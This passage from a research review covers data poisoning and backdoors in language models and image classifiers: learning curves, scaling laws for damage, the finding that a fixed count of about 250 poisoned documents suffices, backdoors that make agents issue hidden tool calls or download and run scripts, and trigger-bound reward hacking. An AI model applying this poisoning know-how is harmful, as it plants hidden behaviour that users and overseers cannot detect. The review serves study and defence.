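For example, a model with a single parameter w might have a clean loss of w², which is lowest at w = 0, and a loss of (w − 2)² on both poisoned training data and triggered tests. Without regularisation, H is 2 and both gradients at w = 0 are −4, so the slope is −(−4)(−4)/2 = −8. As β rises from 0 to 1, the best w moves from 0 to 1 and the triggered loss falls from 4 to 1. Adding a penalty of 3w² raises H to 8, so the slope is −2 and the triggered loss falls only to 2.56.

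The slope of the backdoor learning curve is a sum of influence functions, one for each pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test example. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang used it in 2017 to find the training examples most relevant to a model's predictions.

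Because slopes can be arbitrarily steep, Cinà and colleagues squeeze them into a range from −1 to 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(slope)

A slope of −1 gives a θ of 0.5, and a slope of −10 gives about 0.94. In the one-parameter example, regularisation lowers θ from 0.92 to 0.70. A θ near zero means that the triggered loss does not begin to fall as the poison gains weight, so the model resists the backdoor. θ changes little once the slope is steep, rising only from 0.994 to 0.999 between slopes of −100 and −1,000.

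### What the experiments on image classifiers found

Cinà and colleagues tested the curve on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and larger photographs (Imagenette). Most of their classifiers were convex learners, simple models whose training loss has a single minimum, so training reliably finds the best parameters. These were support vector machines, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers, each trained on 1,500 examples to tell two classes apart. They also fine-tuned two deep networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on all ten Imagenette classes. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the digits and small photographs, and a faint pattern over the larger photographs.

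They varied the strength of regularisation, the share of poisoned examples (1%, 10% or 20% for the convex learners) and the size or visibility of the trigger. The curves fell faster with weaker regularisation, more poison, and larger or more visible triggers. When the classifier was flexible enough, its loss on clean images barely changed, even with a lot of poison.

At some settings, a convex classifier was accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. Support vector machines with curved decision boundaries did this best when regularisation was strong and the boundary could not bend much. Cinà and colleagues checked this by retraining such classifiers on poisoned data at each setting, and found a similar region of safe settings. One sentence in the paper places the region for linear classifiers at weak regularisation, which conflicts with its other results and may be a slip. Larger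 or more visible triggers shrank the region. Cinà and colleagues advise regularising as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy.

This fits Manoj and Blum's account of backdoors as a use of spare capacity, since regularisation leaves a classifier with less of it. The training images that most influenced a prediction also support this account, because many of the top seven contained the trigger in flexible classifiers, which was not the case in simple ones.

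The slope was much less useful for the deep networks. The exact formula is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by training one network at β = 0 and another at a small weight h, then dividing the difference in loss by h. With h = 0.01, all eight combinations of network, training length and poison share had a θ between 0.9955 and 0.9992, while the accuracy of the attack ranged from 42% to 95%. This is partly because θ compresses steep slopes into a narrow range, so those two values correspond to slopes of roughly −140 and −800. But compression can't explain the results for ResNet18 after ten passes over the data, where θ was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison. The two slopes were within about 2% of each other, although the attack's accuracy rose from 42% to 88%. With h = 1, which measures the entire drop in loss between the clean and the fully poisoned network, θ rose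 only from 0.903 to 0.919.

Cinà and colleagues also tracked how far the parameters themselves move as β increases, using the length of the parameter vector, ρ, and its change of direction, ν:

ρ = ‖w(β)‖ and ν = ½ · (1 − cosine of the angle between w(0) and w(β))

A ν of 0 means no change of direction, and a ν of 1 means a complete reversal. In linear classifiers, ρ grew as the model learned the backdoor, which suggests that the classifier had to become more complex to fit it. The most flexible support vector machines learned the backdoor without an increase in ρ. This measure covers only convex learners. In a deep network, a parameter's importance depends on its layer, so the same distance can mean very different things. Cinà and colleagues leave that problem open.

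No published study appears to apply the backdoor learning curve to language models. The journal version of the work, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), also uses image classifiers. The method suits pretraining poorly, because each point on the curve would need its own training run and because the derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum, which pretraining usually stops short of. Fine-tuning would be easier, since runs are short and an experimenter can multiply the loss on poisoned examples by β. The results for deep networks suggest plotting the whole curve instead of relying on its initial slope.

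### What a defender can learn from each measure

| Measure | Horizontal axis | What the defender needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-performance gap, Δ | Training progress | A matched clean run | How much the poison harms ordinary performance |
| Attack-success curve | Training progress, or poisoned examples seen | The trigger and a test for the planted behaviour | How much exposure it takes to plant the behaviour |
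| Backdoor learning curve | Weight β on the poison | Poisoned training examples and triggered tests | How readily a model with given settings learns a backdoor |

An older experiment on images shows how far the first two kinds of measure can diverge. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports 72 training runs at each of three poison levels (0%, 0.5% and 5%). The attacker wanted the model to mislabel one particular image. Accuracy on ordinary test images climbed to about 80% at all three poison levels, and the curves were indistinguishable. The loss on the attacker's goal settled at a clearly different value for each level. A victim would not normally see these loss curves, because only the attacker knows which image to test.

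A developer who suspects that a dataset contains poison also doesn't know the trigger, so can't plot attack success. The developer may also have no version of the data known to be clean, and so no way to train the baseline for Δ. These measures are more useful for rehearsals, in which the developer plants harmless poison of a known kind and observes the effect. Δ then shows whether a large amount of bad text that got past the filters would noticeably weaken the model. The slope can help the developer choose settings for a simple classifier, such as a spam filter, without retraining it on poisoned data for every setting.

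A developer can compare the exposure n_c with an estimate of how much text an outsider could get into the corpus. If n_c is 144 documents in a rehearsal and the filters would probably let through only 20, the developer has some margin against that attack. The margin may not hold for a different trigger or behaviour. In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, classifiers learned the backdoor faster when the trigger was larger or more visible, and a real attacker can try many triggers before choosing one.

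## How fast does general performance fall as the share of poison grows?

Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, measures the damage done by a given share of poison. Halder and colleagues measured Δ at several shares, for language models of five sizes, to see how the damage grows. They fitted the results with a power law whose exponent is usually not a whole number. That would matter to anyone estimating the harm from a tiny share of poison, because they would have to extrapolate from much larger shares.

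### The experiment and the fitted law

The models follow the design of OLMo, a family of open language models, and their training text came from C4, a public collection of web pages. Halder and colleagues used a published formula to set the number of training tokens for each model, but they gave the largest model twice the number from the formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
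|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion | 64 |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion | 33 |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion | 28 |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion | 21 |
| 1,287 million | 39.9 billion | 31 |

Each poisoned sequence is formatted as a chat in which the user's message contains the trigger, a small Japanese full stop repeated ten times. The assistant replies either with random characters or with a French translation of the first 300 tokens of an English document. Halder and colleagues wanted to measure general damage, so they used higher poison rates (counted in tokens) than backdoor studies do.

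For both kinds of poison, they found that approximately

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope a and an intercept set by C. Doubling the poison rate multiplies the damage by 2^a, which is 2 if a is 1, about 2.8 if a is 1.5, and 4 if a is 2.

Neither a nor C is fixed. Early in training, the slope is close to 1 at every model size. It then falls below 1 in the smaller models and rises above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the token budgets, both the slope and the intercept are higher for larger models. Larger models don't necessarily lose more performance at every poison rate, however, because a steeper line with a higher intercept can cross a flatter one. With made-up values, a small model with C = 1 and a = 1 would lose less than a large one with C = 2 and a = 1.2 at poison rates above 3%, and more at rates below that.

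Differences in training also complicate the comparison between sizes. The smallest model had three times as many tokens per parameter as the 774-million-parameter model, and the largest had its doubled training budget. If the slope changes during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the length of training.

### Why a smooth loss predicts a square

The simplest theory of poisoning gives an exponent of exactly 2. Take a model with one parameter w, a clean loss of w²/2 and a poison loss of (w − 2)²/2. Both losses have a curvature of 1, and their lowest points are 2 apart. Training on the mixture minimises

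(1 − ε) · w²/2 + ε · (w − 2)²/2

which is lowest at w = 2ε. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss at the new position is (2ε)²/2, or 2ε². At ε = 0.01 the poison costs 0.0002, and at ε = 0.1 it costs 0.02. Ten times as much poison does a hundred times as much damage, because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point and a small step away from there costs almost nothing.

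Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters. The poison shifts the parameters by −εH⁻¹g, as described earlier, and the rise in test loss is

(ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

plus terms in ε³ and higher. Here G is the curvature of the test loss, H that of the clean training loss, and g the gradient of the poison loss. The proof needs the losses to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near that point, and it needs them to curve upwards in every direction. These conditions allow only whole-number powers of ε. A further condition, that the test loss is also at its lowest point there, removes the term in ε itself and leaves ε² as the leading one.

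Halder and colleagues call this result an analyticity barrier. If the exponent really is 1.3, for example, at least one condition must fail, and adding parameters or layers to a smooth model will not help.

However, a fitted slope of 1.3 is weaker evidence of a true exponent of 1.3 than this suggests. Suppose the test loss in the example is (w + 0.1)²/2, so that even the clean model is slightly off the optimum for the test text. The poison then raises the test loss by 0.2ε + 2ε², which is 0.0022 at ε = 0.01 and 0.04 at ε = 0.1. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1.26, even though the formula contains only the first and second powers of ε. The curve's actual slope rises from 1.09 at the lower rate to 1.5 at the higher one, but an experimenter would need many poison rates and repeated runs to tell that slight bend from noise.

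A term proportional to ε is very likely in pretraining, if only because a poisoned model has seen less clean text than its baseline at any given step. Halder and colleagues accept that a model can have such a term if its training stops early, but argue that the term does not explain the fractional exponents of their larger models.

Slopes below 1 need a different explanation, since adding a positive term in ε² to a positive term in ε can only make the line steeper. Chance could produce them, because all the poisoned runs of a given size share a clean baseline, and if that baseline's loss happens to be low, every Δ rises by about the same amount. Suppose the true damage is 0.2ε and the clean run's loss is lower than usual by 0.008, one standard deviation in the 300-million-parameter runs described earlier. The measured damage at poison rates of 1% and 10% would then be about 0.010 and 0.028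 instead of 0.002 and 0.020, and the slope would drop from 1 to 0.45. Longer runs may vary less than that, but without repeated baselines it is hard to know how much of a shallow slope is due to chance.

### How a cutoff can change the exponent

Halder and colleagues propose a solution that starts with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. In their model, the chance that an example's size exceeds u is u^(−q), where the tail parameter q must be above 1. A smaller q makes extreme examples more common.

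A learner might limit the influence of any one example to some cutoff τ. Lowering the cutoff reduces the harm each poisoned example can do, but it also discards more of the signal in the rare clean examples. The best cutoff balances these losses, and it rises as the share of poison, ε, falls. Because the cutoff changes with ε, the damage can contain fractional powers of ε, rather than only the whole powers that a fixed cutoff would give.

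Halder and colleagues work this out for a form of linear regression in which each training example carries information about just one parameter, chosen at random. Clean examples have heavy-tailed sizes and correct labels. A poisoned example's label is wrong by an amount proportional to the cutoff, as if the attacker knew the cutoff and pushed almost as hard as it allowed.

The outcome depends on how much data there is for each parameter. When there is plenty, every parameter receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison to an average pull of about ετ. The clean signal lost to the cutoff is about τ^(−(q−1)), and the damage is the square of their sum. When there are only a few examples per parameter, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example shifts a parameter by about τ because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. A share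 of parameters proportional to ε then has a squared error of about τ², so the poison adds an error of about ετ² overall. Here is the case q = 2, without the constants.

| | Many examples per parameter | Few examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at cutoff τ | (1/τ + ετ)² | 1/τ² + ετ² |
| Best cutoff | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−1/4) |
| Damage at ε = 1% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Damage at ε = 0.01% | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
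| Exponent a | 1 | 0.5 |

When q = 2, cutting the share of poison a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold if data are plentiful, but only tenfold if they are scarce. For general q, the damage scales as the share of poison raised to the power 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful and q/(q + 2) when they are scarce.

The exponent depends on which limit is taken first. If the data per parameter grow without bound before the poison rate shrinks, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, it is q/(q + 2). When q is above about 1.24, the exponent is lower in the second case, where data are scarcer, so performance recovers more slowly as poison is removed. When q is below that value, recovery is slower in the first case.

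Halder and colleagues simulated the regression with q between 1.5 and 4, and the measured exponents followed both formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as they raised the ratio of parameters to data. The formulas are proved, but for a regression in which no example affects more than one parameter, whereas an example used to train a language model affects many.

### Training time as a possible cutoff

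Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as a cutoff of this kind in language model pretraining, where nobody sets one deliberately. Near the end of a run, in a direction where the loss has curvature λ, training for a time T (the sum of the step sizes) covers a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the remaining distance to the optimum. With T = 100, training covers almost the whole distance if the curvature is 1, 63% of it if the curvature is 0.01, and only 1% if the curvature is 0.0001. The model learns very little in directions where 1/λ is far above T, so T acts as a cutoff on 1/λ.

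Longer training picks up more of the clean signal in the flat directions. It also gives the poison time to act there, and a weak pull can move the parameters a long way where the loss is flat. If the unlearned clean signal shrinks as T^(−r) and the influence of the poison grows as T^s, balancing the two gives an exponent of

a = 2r / (r + s)

This works only if the model has a great many nearly flat directions, with no sharp lower limit on curvature. Halder and colleagues looked for them in a separate model of 168 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. They could measure the distribution of curvatures down to a few hundred-millionths of the largest. Near the bottom of that range, the share of directions with curvature below x was roughly proportional to x^0.3, so making x a thousand times smaller reduced the share only about eightfold. With the value 0.3 and the paper's neutral choices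 for the unmeasured quantities, r is 0.65, s is 0.5, and the exponent is 1.13.

The flat directions were measured, though on one model, and the power law for Δ was fitted to trained models. The connection between them is mostly assumed. Halder and colleagues treat the loss as quadratic around a late checkpoint and treat the training method's scaling of each parameter's steps as fixed. They also assume that the unlearned clean signal and the pull of the poison are both spread over the flat directions according to power laws. They write that several of these assumptions still lack experimental support, and they offer the account as a plausible mechanism.

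To apply their theory to their experiments, Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were about as long as the balancing time, which looks especially doubtful. The exponent 2r/(r + s) appears when each poison rate is judged at its own balancing time, and that time is longer for smaller rates. With r and s as above, a tenfold cut in poison would require about 7.4 times as much training. But the experiments compare all poison rates at the same point in training. At a fixed T, the theory's expression for the damage is a term in ε plus a term in ε², which can look like a fractional power over a limited range, as in the one-parameter example.

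The regression also suggests that the fitted law is unreliable at very low poison rates, because the exponent changes once poison is rare enough compared with the ratio of parameters to data. The possible exponents still give a useful range for the damage. Suppose that 10% poison raises perplexity by 2%, and that an outsider can poison only 0.001% of the data, the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted comments. With an exponent of 1, perplexity would rise by 0.0002%. With an exponent of 0.5, it would rise by 0.02%, still well below the usual difference between two clean runs with different seeds. An attacker who can add only traces of poison is therefore unlikely to reduce a model's general performance.

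### Damage from poison and damage from missing text

Other researchers have studied corrupted data without an attacker in mind. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extend the standard formula for pretraining loss with a measure of quality, Q:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the share of training samples left intact. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small eight-layer language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted up to half of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They ran every combination of dataset size and corruption level three times, for a total of 63 runs.

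For language modelling, the fit gives β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. With 1 billion tokens, the fitted loss rises by 0.017 when 10% of samples are corrupted and by 0.126 when 50% are. The slope between those points on logarithmic axes is 1.25. Yet the formula is smooth in this range, and for small amounts of corruption the damage is proportional to the corrupted share. This law, although fitted to real models, would therefore look like a power law with a fractional exponent to someone who sampled only the higher rates.

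In the formula from Subramanyam and colleagues, the amount of clean data that would give the same loss is D · Q^(γ/β), and γ/β is 1.01. With half the samples corrupted, the model therefore does about as well as if it had trained on only the clean half. The corrupted samples contributed almost nothing, but they did hardly any harm beyond replacing clean ones. This supports a less optimistic reading than that of Subramanyam and colleagues, who take a γ well below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate corruption. In a parallel experiment on translation, where the corruption blanked out tokens instead of swapping them, γ/β was about 0.69, so a corrupted sample contributed roughly a quarter as much as a clean one.

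Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similarly mild effects with a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When random tokens made up 5% of the training data, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%. Four times the noise therefore caused about five times the increase in loss, which implies an exponent of 1.16, though rounding in the 0.2% figure alone would allow anything from 1.0 to about 1.4. The increase was even smaller when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text, so part of it again came from having less clean text.

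Their explanation is that random noise never shares a context with real writing, so a flexible model can learn to predict nonsense after nonsense without changing what it predicts after ordinary English. Halder and colleagues' poison may be mild for the same reason, since every poisoned reply follows a string of punctuation that is very unlikely to appear in clean text. Bad text without a marker like this, such as subtly wrong prose, could well do more damage at the same rate, but neither experiment tested it.

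The measured damage also depends on the test text. On arXiv and Wikipedia articles, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the clean model. So the part of the damage proportional to ε can be negative if the poison happens to push the model towards the test text.

When bad examples give wrong answers to ordinary questions, theory suggests instead that the added error grows with the square of their share, as in the smooth-loss argument. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyses a regression trained on real data mixed with synthetic data that follow a slightly different rule. With ample data, a synthetic share p adds an error of about p² times a measure of how far the rules differ. This error persists as the dataset grows if the synthetic share stays the same. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that it also persists when the model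 learns by small steps that shrink over time, as language models do, and that a two-stage training schedule can remove it.

Subramanyam and colleagues' formula has no such floor. For the same share of corrupted samples, it predicts only 40% as much damage at 10 billion tokens as at 1 billion. The two results need not conflict. Random tokens mostly waste training steps, which more data makes up for, but examples that consistently teach a wrong rule keep pulling the model towards it as the dataset grows, if their share stays the same.

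### When training breaks down

All these laws describe runs that finish normally. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, show that noise can also make training fail. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on text with random tokens mixed in, using 20 seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the clean runs diverged. Four example runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise differed only in their seeds, and two of them diverged.

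Divergence was more likely with more noise and in larger models, mainly because larger models had more layers. In the most extreme case, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise. These runs stopped after about 5 billion tokens, so the results don't include any later failures. However, the models lacked a normalisation step that some developers use to stabilise training, and models with it might diverge less often.

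Zhang and colleagues found that noise drawn from only five tokens caused far more failures than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and the choice of those five made little difference. Inserting noise between the clean tokens was worse than overwriting them. Ru and colleagues saw no divergence even at 20% noise, possibly because they drew their noise from the whole vocabulary and used one small model.

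A power law fitted to single runs could miss this danger. At 5% noise, only three of the 20 runs of the 35-layer model diverged, so an experimenter who trained just one would probably have seen no divergence. To reach that level in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 500 billion tokens of noise, and long stretches built from five repeated tokens are easy to filter out. The developer would also notice the divergence. Zhang and colleagues found a way to distinguish noisy data from another common cause of divergence, training steps that are too large, by using the model's attention scores, which set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Runs that diverged because of large steps had peak scores above about 4,000 early in training, whereas runs with noisy data began to diverge at about 1,800.

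## Does an attack need a share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

The damage poison does to general performance depends on its share of the training data, so a larger corpus dilutes a fixed amount of poison. Researchers used to describe backdoors in the same terms. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* lists the ratio of poisoned data among the three factors that determine how well a backdoor works, and earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, but in October 2025 Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model of that size with 420,000 poisoned tokens.

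### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They repeated each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 runs.

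Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens. Researchers can test at any point in pretraining whether the trigger makes the model write gibberish. A backdoor that switches off refusals, by contrast, has no visible effect until the model has learned to refuse.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a 22-fold difference. Yet 250 documents raised the perplexity of triggered output far above the success threshold of 50 at every model size. The attack always failed with 100 documents.

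These final results only place the required number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, but the learning curves narrow that range. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes what share of training was complete when each curve began to rise. Multiplying that share by the total number of poisoned documents gives the number the model had seen by then.

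| Run | Training completed when the curve rises | Poisoned documents seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 250 documents | 45% | 113 |
| 7 and 13 billion, 250 documents | 55–60% | 138–150 |
| 600 million, 250 documents | 75% | 188 |
| All four sizes, 500 documents | 20–25% | 100–125 |

The curves for 500 poisoned documents rise much earlier than those for 250 when plotted against training progress, but they nearly line up when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen. The runs with 100 documents ended just before reaching the number at which the other curves began to rise sharply, which probably explains why those attacks failed.

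The results did not agree perfectly across model sizes. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and reached a perplexity increase of only about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. A larger model also sees more clean text but may need fewer examples to learn something. If these effects roughly cancel, the number of documents needed will look constant even though clean text matters. The extra runs on half and double the data rule out a large effect of clean text, at least over a fourfold range. In the model with 600 million parameters, the curve rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

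### Switching to German

To check that the result was not peculiar to gibberish, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints, and continued its pretraining on a mixture of clean and poisoned batches. Poison filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch, and such a batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. (The paper gives the range of poison rates as 0.1% to 5%, but these settings imply 2% to 50%.)

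Packing more poison into each batch changed the number of poisoned examples the model needed, but spacing the poisoned batches further apart made almost no difference. The researchers also fed entirely poisoned batches to checkpoints from a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and the end. With the step size held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. But four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. The number needed is therefore fixed only across attacks that deliver the poison in a similar way.

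Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean batches alone, in most cases for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount. How they had mixed in the poison affected how fast the backdoor faded, but they had too few cases to find a rule. A short simulation of post-training removed the backdoor much faster.

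### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They used a program that searches for simple formulas to summarise the results:

S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about three more examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

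The step size mattered more. In experiments that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, cutting the step size sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The dataset in the Llama experiment also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. The model therefore always trained on equal numbers of both kinds, and only the amount of harmless, unrelated data varied.

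*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, using 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The backdoor made an agent issue hidden tool calls, and a run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This suggests that *Kerkoporta*, the attack on coding agents that seemed to need poison rates of 25% to 50%, may also have needed a certain number of examples rather than a share. That study used the same number of original clean examples throughout, so those rates corresponded to 600 to 1,200 poisoned examples.

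The number of poisoned examples needed can vary widely between attacks. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model began to learn a backdoor from 15 or fewer.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, no agent produced the command. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agents produced it at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. The lack of a consistent trend with size may be due to chance, since each model was trained only once. With more poisoned documents, three runs of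 the largest model that differed only in their random seeds gave rates from 3.8% to 20%.

Document length explains part of the contrast with Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' documents contained only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held an eighth as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues used in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them, which held slightly more tokens than that experiment used, still produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. The behaviour was harder to learn and also had to survive post-training, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

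### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, clean data mixed with the poison did little to stop an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes attacks that depend on that clean data.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The results contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as its favourite colour. It never answered in German, with or without the name Michael in the prompt.

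They then added number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The more of these clean lists they added, the more often the model answered Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it did so 72% of the time, and it still answered everyone else in English.

More clean data also means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they had used on the largest mixture. The rate stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave a rate of at most 4%. When they removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

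They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was 0% again when all were poisoned. When they repeated the experiment with new data, the rate was 36.7% at a 30% share and peaked at a 35% share, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Three other experiments gave a similar result without subliminal learning. The table shows how often each model behaved as the attacker intended when the trigger was present.

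| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples in the mixture | Rate with poison alone | Rate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German numbers | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Reward hacking | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the bird experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples answered other users with names from the same book that are still in use. This mixture made Qwen3-8B respond to Michael like someone from the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had accepted from a similar model and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them, so the true rate may be nearer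 40% than the measured 72%. Extra training probably doesn't explain the rise, because Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, reached 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and only 7.7% with 100, for the same total number of examples and training steps.

Reward hacking means passing a test without doing what the test is meant to check. In the poisoned examples, an assistant did this under a system prompt with the instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The mixture raised the rate to 15.7% under the grading-script prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model, and left it unchanged under the ordinary prompt. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, but every run had the same number of examples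 and training steps.

The digit experiment used a small image classifier. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The classifier also trained on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch, and the table shows how often it mistook those digits for 7s when they had the patch. Adding clean digits from 0 to 4 made this error six times as common, although each poisoned image then appeared less often in training. Even without those clean digits, the classifier mistook digits from 0 to 4 for 7s almost every time they had the patch, and 83.5% of the time when they didn't. Adding the clean digits made this error depend on the patch and spread it to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

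The clean data had to resemble the poison to have its full effect. When general instructions and answers replaced all the matching clean data, they had no effect in the German and bird experiments. In the reward-hacking experiment, they raised misalignment to 9.7%, less than the matching answers did. Clarke and colleagues also found that risky financial advice made a model misaligned without any clean data, and that adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

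Clean data also could not make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German at about 500 poisoned lists, and never did so at 400. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean lists weakened the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned list each. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack still worked when batches averaged fewer than one.

### A regression with two features

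Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression on two features. One represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger. A poisoned row has both features and shows the trait. A clean row has only the task and doesn't show the trait. If the clean tasks match the poisoned ones exactly, the regression finds the task weight u and the trigger weight v that minimise

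n_p · (1 − u − v)² + n_c · u² + a · u² + c · v²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean rows, and a and c are penalties that keep the weights small.

The simplest case has equal penalties, a = c = 1, with 100 poisoned rows and no clean ones. The two features always occur together, so the regression gives each the same weight, 100/201, or about 0.50. With 1,000 clean rows added, any weight on the task causes an error in each of them, so the task weight drops to about 0.001 and the trigger weight rises to about 0.99. A question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the trigger weight determines how strongly the trait appears in the answer.

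With equal penalties, though, the poison alone would already produce half the effect, whereas in the main experiment it produced none. Clarke and colleagues therefore assume that a is much smaller than c. They argue that a model represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so a small change to the task weight is enough to account for the trait. The general solution is

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

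where q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values they chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned rows alone give a trigger weight of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean rows raises it to 0.76. Unrelated rows leave it at 0.03.

The regression does not account for three results. When a is much smaller than c, it predicts that poison alone will never have much effect, but 200,000 poisoned lists alone made Gemma-3-4b-it answer Michael in German every time. For a dataset of fixed size with perfectly matching tasks, it puts the peak at 50% poison, well above the observed 30% to 35%. It also doesn't model batches, so it can't explain why additional clean data eventually weakened the smallest attacks.

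### When count, share or contrast matters

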